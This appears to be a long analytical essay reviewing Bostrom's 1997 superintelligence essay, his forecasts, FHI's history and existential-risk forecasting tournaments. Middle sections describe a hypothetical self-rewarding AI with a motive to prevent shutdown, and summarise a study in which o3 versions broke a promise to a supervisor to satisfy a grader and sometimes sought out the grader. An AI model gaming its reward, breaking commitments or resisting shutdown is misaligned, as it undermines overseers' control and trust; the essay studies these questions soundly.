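AI now does part of the research on AI, a further route that Bostrom did not include among his grounds for the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

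Bostrom deserves credit for defining superintelligence without tying it to one technology, because his forecast could still come true after neuroscience fell behind. If his predicted date proves accurate, that would be weaker evidence of his skill as a forecaster, because his reasons for it would have been partly wrong.

### Machines nobody can build yet

Bostrom thought strong nanotechnology might arrive "perhaps even within a few decades". He based this on Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), an example of what Drexler called exploratory engineering or theoretical applied science. An exploratory engineer designs machines that nobody can yet make but that are consistent with known physical laws and the limits of real materials. The aim is to foresee what later technology could do, so that people have time to prepare for its dangers.

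Such a design can show that a machine is possible, but not how long it will take to build. Bostrom recognized that nanomachines would be good tools for making nanomachines, but that somebody has to make the first ones without them. As signs of progress, he mentioned IBM's logo, which researchers had spelled out in 35 xenon atoms, and the first atom laser. Both showed finer control over atoms, but neither was close to a machine that could copy itself.

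Bostrom also expected superintelligence and nanotechnology each to lead to the other. A superintelligent machine could tell us how to build nanomachines, and nanomachines could build a working replica of a brilliant brain that runs far faster than the original. If he was right, the two forecasts will probably both come true or both fail.

Bostrom's Technology Postulate holds that, if civilisation survives, several of six things will be technologically feasible within 70 years: superhuman intelligence, constant happiness, unlimited lifespan, uploading into a virtual reality, the start of galactic colonisation, and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that with strong nanotechnology "almost everything will be possible", so a single breakthrough could make most of the list feasible. He called the postulate testable, most simply by waiting 70 years. But he didn't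 say how many count as "several", and a technology can be feasible without anyone having built it, so people could still disagree in 2067 about whether he was right.

| Claim in the essay | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain builds an artificial brain of a billion neurons (the project's goal, which Bostrom reported) | 2001 | Missed |
| Neuroscience supplies the basic principles of human cortical networks ("hopefully") | About 2017 | Missed; there is still no complete account for programmers to copy |
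| Strong nanotechnology becomes available ("perhaps") | "A few decades", so no exact date | Not achieved |
| Superintelligence, more than 50% likely | 2037 | Open; AI leads the best humans in some fields but not in every way |
| Technology Postulate | 2067 | Open |

The two claims whose deadlines have passed both concerned brain-like computing, and Bostrom gave no probability for either. His superintelligence forecast is the only one in the table for which he gave a probability, and he gave only a lower limit. A single outcome in 2037 will be weak evidence of his accuracy.

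### A machine that can reward itself

Bostrom wanted a new discipline, the "philosophy of superintelligence", and listed questions for it: whether designers could program a superintelligence to be good, whether it could outwit humans who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. Researchers now study versions of all three questions with current AI, for instance by having one model monitor another.

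As an example of this work, Bostrom considered what would motivate an "autopotent" system, one with complete power over itself and a good general understanding of how it works. Suppose its makers want it to solve a hard physics problem and promise it pleasure as a reward. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, it will ignore the problem, because it can much more easily switch the pleasure on directly, as intensely and for as long as it likes. It could even rewire itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem.

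Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist". He proposed giving the system an ultimate goal in the outside world. If its goal is to solve the physics problem, neither pleasure nor a false belief that it has succeeded will achieve that, and it knows this. He thought pleasure could still play some part if the system also valued leaving its own motivation alone.

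The argument shows that the pleasure-seeking system would be useless to its makers, but not that it would be unstable. Once the system has set its pleasure to the maximum, it has no reason to change anything about itself, so its motivation is about as stable as a motivation can be. Only its interest in physics was unstable. A superintelligence that wanted its pleasure to last would also think to maintain the power supply it needs to survive.

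Bostrom assumed, in brackets, that the system was convinced its supervisors wouldn't interfere. Without that assumption, a system that wants uninterrupted pleasure has a motive to stop anyone from switching it off. It could be very dangerous even if it were useless for physics.

### What trained models do for reward

The argument also assumes that a system trained with rewards will have reward as its goal, but a model may instead learn habits that earn high scores without having any notion of the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

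They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern.

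The grader's influence also grew over the run when the conflict was only about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for its grader's approval, even against its developers' wishes, though it comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks.

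It supports Bostrom's suspicion that rewarding a system for a task may not make it care about the task. It does not test the main step in his argument, because these models could not rewire themselves or switch on their own reward. Højmark and colleagues also did not try to separate models that seek approval for its own sake from those that seek it as a means to something else, and his argument concerns only the first kind. On some tests, the o3 versions looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts, which was the closest any model came to the shortcut he describes.

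The result also exposes a gap in Bostrom's remedy. A grader's verdict is a fact about the outside world, so a model whose goal is a good verdict already has an external goal. Such a model keeps working, as Bostrom predicted, but it may break a promise to get that verdict. His remedy needs the right external goal, and he doesn't explain how designers could instil one when they can reward only what their grader can detect.

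### Do all civilisations end up alike?

Bostrom argued that goals matter for forecasting because the more powerful people become, the more the world will reflect what they want. Technology may also let them choose their desires. Someone who wishes she enjoyed exercise could make herself enjoy it. Her higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, would then shape her ordinary ones. To predict the distant future, it might be enough to know the laws of physics and the higher-order desires of whoever holds most power when such technology arrives.

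This led him to consider the convergence thesis, which says that civilisations tend towards a common end whatever their starting point. Bostrom found the thesis too vague and tried to sharpen it by asking which civilisations count as "possible", how similar their fates must be, and who "we" are. If every civilisation we could turn ours into would meet the same fate, we could not change the long run.

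In his track hypothesis, which is weaker, civilisations like ours face one or a few "tracks", courses of development they are unlikely to leave once they have started. He illustrated it with a story he called "somewhat ludicrous", in which one of two religions always arises, takes over the planet with drugs and brain implants, and then fills the cosmos with giant prayer wheels. Chance decides which religion wins, but the outcome hardly varies after that.

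The argument that civilisations develop along a few tracks is that as agents gain power, they make the world conform more closely to their desires. If influential agents share only a few highest-level desires, civilisations can end up in only a few states. One would also have to show that civilisations approach each state in much the same way. Bostrom suggested some candidate end states "out of the hat", including maximal pleasure, deep experiences and maximal reproduction. He added annihilation, which could happen without anyone wanting it.

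The argument depends almost entirely on there being few such desires, and Bostrom gave no evidence for that. If there are many, greater power makes civilisations less alike, because each can remake its surroundings to suit its own aims. Competition could also produce an outcome that nobody wanted, for example if the groups that reproduced fastest crowded out the rest.

In 1997 Bostrom suggested that if there were a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately, every superintelligence might discover it and act on it, which could explain why we see no aliens. His later work casts doubt on this convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in *Superintelligence*, he defended the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could fully understand an ethical argument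 against colonisation and ignore it, because the argument has no bearing on paperclips.

Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't strictly contradict the track hypothesis, which is about which futures are likely. Even if almost any goal is possible, designers or competition might produce only a few. But orthogonality removes one reason to expect a common destination, the idea that sufficiently intelligent beings will come to want the same things. Bostrom had already made similar points in the 1997 essay, where he warned against assuming that human psychology carries over to superintelligences and doubted that they would pursue intellectual or spiritual interests unless someone built them to.

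The essay also describes a kind of convergence that is compatible with the later thesis. Bostrom wrote that a civilisation can have more of whatever it values by colonising space. Agents with quite different final goals may therefore seek the same resources, a point he later developed under the name "instrumental convergence". Because this convergence favours expansion, it is harder to explain the empty sky by the restraint of superintelligent machines.

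## From the essay to a research field, and the tests of its method

Bostrom gave most of the essay's topics only a few paragraphs. Over the next six years he developed several of them into papers, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where researchers could work on such questions full time.

### Naming existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) grouped dangers that the essay had discussed separately under one name. An existential risk is one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A war that humanity could recover from does not count, however many people it killed. Bostrom wanted a separate category because people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is impossible when the first error cannot be undone.

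Bostrom sorted the risks into four classes. Three of the classes refer to "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has given people abilities far beyond those humans have now.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases self-copying nanomachines that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Humans live on but never reach posthumanity | A stable world government stops technological progress |
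| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind becomes superintelligent and imposes its preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on "hobbies" |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, while asteroids and comets came tenth of eleven. His example of bad programming exposes a danger in the 1997 essay's suggestion of giving a self-modifying machine an external goal, such as solving a physics problem. In the 2002 example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

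Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He wrote that one could estimate this probability directly, by adding up separate estimates for each disaster, or indirectly, from general considerations such as the Great Filter. But he published no probabilities for the individual disasters, so readers can't reconstruct how he reached 25%. He also didn't specify the period the figure covers. The Doomsday argument probably contributed little to it, because by 2002 he believed that the argument might be sound in theory but that applying it to our actual situation would be a mistake.

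### The simulation argument

The third bang on the list was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. Bostrom had raised the idea of a simulated universe in 1997, crediting it to Moravec. He knew of no good reason why anyone would run such a simulation, though he suggested curiosity or art, and he called the discussion "very wild speculation". He already reasoned by counting worlds. If the simulators had unlimited computing power, they could run innumerable worlds with small irregularities, such as a table that flies into the air for no reason. We would then probably find ourselves in one of those worlds, but we don't observe such irregularities.

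In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom counted people instead, and considered only advanced civilisations' simulations of their own ancestors. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations each of those runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, there are *fN* simulated people for every real one, so the simulated fraction is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). If only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, but each of those runs a million simulations, then *fN* is 10,000 and 99.99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated.

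The fraction stays small only if *f* or *N* is extremely small. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run large numbers of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The simulation argument doesn't establish which of its three possibilities is true, but it does limit what a person can consistently believe. Someone who expects our descendants to run many simulations of their ancestors can't comfortably deny being in one. The argument needs a weaker principle than the Doomsday argument does, because it requires treating yourself as a random member only of the group whose experiences you can't tell apart from your own.

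It also assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious. Whether it would be is one of the philosophical questions whose practical importance Bostrom had stressed in 1997. Another objection is that if we are simulated, we may be unable to learn anything from our physics about the computers outside the simulation. But someone who relies on this objection already takes the third statement seriously.

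### An institute for polymaths

FHI came close to employing people as the kind of polymath the essay describes. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that Bostrom brought together researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics to study "big-picture questions for human civilization". The institute began with three years of funding and three salaried researchers besides its director. At its peak it had about 40 staff, working on subjects from pandemics to the ethics of digital minds.

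FHI struggled to find polymaths. According to Sandberg, many applicants were too focused on narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their research with anyone else's, so in 2018 the institute started a two-year programme to train young researchers. In 1997 Bostrom had hoped that philosophy would lend the new subject "her old cradle", but FHI's place in the Faculty of Philosophy made it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg accepts part of the blame, since he and his colleagues had put too little effort into university politics.

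One of the institute's methods was to use rough estimates to settle qualitative questions. Suppose you value all future lives equally and wonder whether humanity should hurry to settle space or first make itself safe. If the resources within reach would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them. That is as bad, on average, as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction before settlement begins. A delay of a century wastes only a ten-millionth, so safety should come first even if the billion-year estimate is off by a factor of a hundred. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Such arguments won't persuade anyone who rejects the assumption that all future lives count equally.

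The conclusion is an example of what FHI called a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that radically changes which action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down. Much of the institute's work was a search for more of them. The search has no natural end, because a later consideration can overturn the new judgement too.

FHI also surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level machines. The researchers showed little consensus, and Sandberg sees good reason to doubt that even their combined answers are accurate forecasts. The surveys are useful for learning what AI researchers believe, but they can't replace a record of correct predictions.

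The institute's researchers were sometimes more cautious about probabilities than their critics suggest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be much larger than the risk. Suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment destroys the Earth at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand is badly flawed, and the danger in those cases is one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The published figure is then too low by a factor of about a thousand.

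### How much the field owes to the essay

In the final report, Sandberg writes that FHI members had discussed existential risk from AI for many years, citing the 1997 essay in a footnote. The footnote shows that Bostrom was early to the subject, but it is weak evidence that the essay influenced anyone else, particularly as Bostrom thanks Sandberg in the essay's acknowledgements. AI safety became a major part of FHI's research only after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew that book and eventually became *Superintelligence*.

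Much of the field's material came from people the essay cites. Leslie had published *The End of the World*, a book on human extinction, in 1996. Hanson supplied the Great Filter and later became an associate of FHI. The institute's group blog, Overcoming Bias, became Hanson's personal blog, and LessWrong, a forum where many people first met arguments about AI risk, grew out of it. Bostrom drew on Drexler's work for the danger he ranked first in 2002 and for the defence he discussed, a global "immune system" against hostile nanomachines. Drexler joined FHI in 2011.

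Bostrom's contribution, in the 2002 paper, was to put these subjects under one definition so that researchers could compare an asteroid with a badly programmed machine and ask which deserved more attention. The 1997 essay is better described as an early statement of his plans than as the origin of the field.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Bostrom later compared several estimates in *The Future of Humanity*. Leslie had put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. If the risk is the same in every century, Leslie's 30% is about 7% per century, so Rees's estimate was at least seven times as high. Bostrom took the estimates as a sign that serious researchers agree the risk is substantial, but admitted that people who believe this may be more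 likely to write books about it.

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox examined how researchers arrive at such numbers. They found no single best method but complained that people in the field often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. Bostrom's 25% is open to this complaint because it is a personal opinion with no published working. In a reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum agreed that better estimates usually take more work and added that many decisions don't require a probability. A government can see that it should secure its stocks of smallpox virus without knowing the chance of extinction.

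Some estimates of extinction risk are based on data. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from these hazards had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this kind of reasoning at FHI. One complication, which Bostrom raised in 2002, is that only survivors can do the calculation. The method also can't be extended to engineered viruses or superintelligence, which have no such history.

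Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to what the field is trying to measure. They argue that its leading approach mixes the study of extinction with a moral outlook that few people share, and that it can encourage dangerous remedies. The 2002 paper partly supports both criticisms. Under Bostrom's definition, people who lived happily for a million years without becoming posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster. He also argued that, as a last resort, states should be ready to use force against a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology, which means a doubtful probability could help to justify a war.

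Researchers can answer the objection about values by considering only extinction, which is the same event whatever one thinks of posthumanity. The objection about remedies is harder to answer, because even with an accurate estimate of a danger, we would still have to decide who may use force to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability from the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither is available for extinction caused by AI, so they regard the published numbers as little more than guesses. A good record on ordinary questions can't establish skill with very rare events either, because someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.01% will look almost perfect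 for decades.

One reply is Bostrom's burden-of-proof argument, that people who refuse to state a guess will still act on one. It follows that some judgement is unavoidable, but not that a government should trust anybody's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is reasonable as long as such policies have few drawbacks, but a government deciding whether to halt AI development altogether would need some view of how large the danger was.

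### Philosophers among the prophets

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined how earlier predictions had turned out. They found that experts were generally overconfident and poor at judging when AI would arrive. Two of their five case studies concern philosophers. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI researchers were wrong to expect their early successes to continue, and they credit him with seeing real weaknesses in the programs of the time. John Searle's Chinese room argument is about whether a program that manipulates symbols understands them. It contains almost no predictions about what machines will be able to do, so there is little to check against later events.

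Dreyfus's success is encouraging for Bostrom, since a philosopher saw something that most engineers had missed. But the researchers chose these cases because they were famous, and two philosophers are too few to show how well philosophers forecast in general. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked at FHI, although their findings were unfavorable to people who predict AI's arrival.

### The tournament

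A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022. Over five months, 169 forecasters estimated various risks, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, with money for those who persuaded others. Some were experts on the risks and the rest were superforecasters. Posts written with the organisers differ on the split. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and Williams gives the reverse.

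The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The figures are medians for the period up to 2100.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In the discussion below the announcement, some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. But the failure to converge casts some doubt on Bostrom's hope that informed people will come to agree if they think hard enough.

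The experts were also an unusual sample. According to figures that readers quoted from the full report, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 6% may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months discussing existential risk.

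Estimates also depended on how the questions were worded. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The size of this effect surprised one of the institute's employees, who nevertheless expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants because they had more practice with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 1% and 6%.

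### Equal scores, different mistakes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The typical superforecaster or expert did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

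Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

The forecasts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on hydrogen, which can't be seen from their equal scores. This may be because specialists expect more of their own technology, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow.

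The important finding for Bostrom's proposal is that accuracy on these questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently think extinction more or less likely than the others did. The institute therefore can't use the short-range scores to decide between 6% and 1%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

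Neither set of results gives a separate score for philosophers. Some may have taken part as experts on existential risk, but nobody has published a comparison that would show whether their training helped.

### AI forecasters and the year 2100

AI systems, a different kind of generalist, have begun to compete with human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions.

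A language model is trained on a far wider range of text than any philosopher could read, so success in these comparisons would suggest that broad knowledge, combined with practice at forecasting, can produce good short-range predictions. An AI system can also answer thousands of questions in a few months and so build up a record much faster than a person. But these questions are resolved soon, and the tournament gives little reason to think that success with them carries over to forecasts about extinction.

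Waiting will not do much to settle which estimate is right either. The superforecasters put the chance that humanity will still be here in 2100 at 99%, and the experts put it at 94%. If humanity does survive, someone who began with no preference between the two estimates should then be about 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure.
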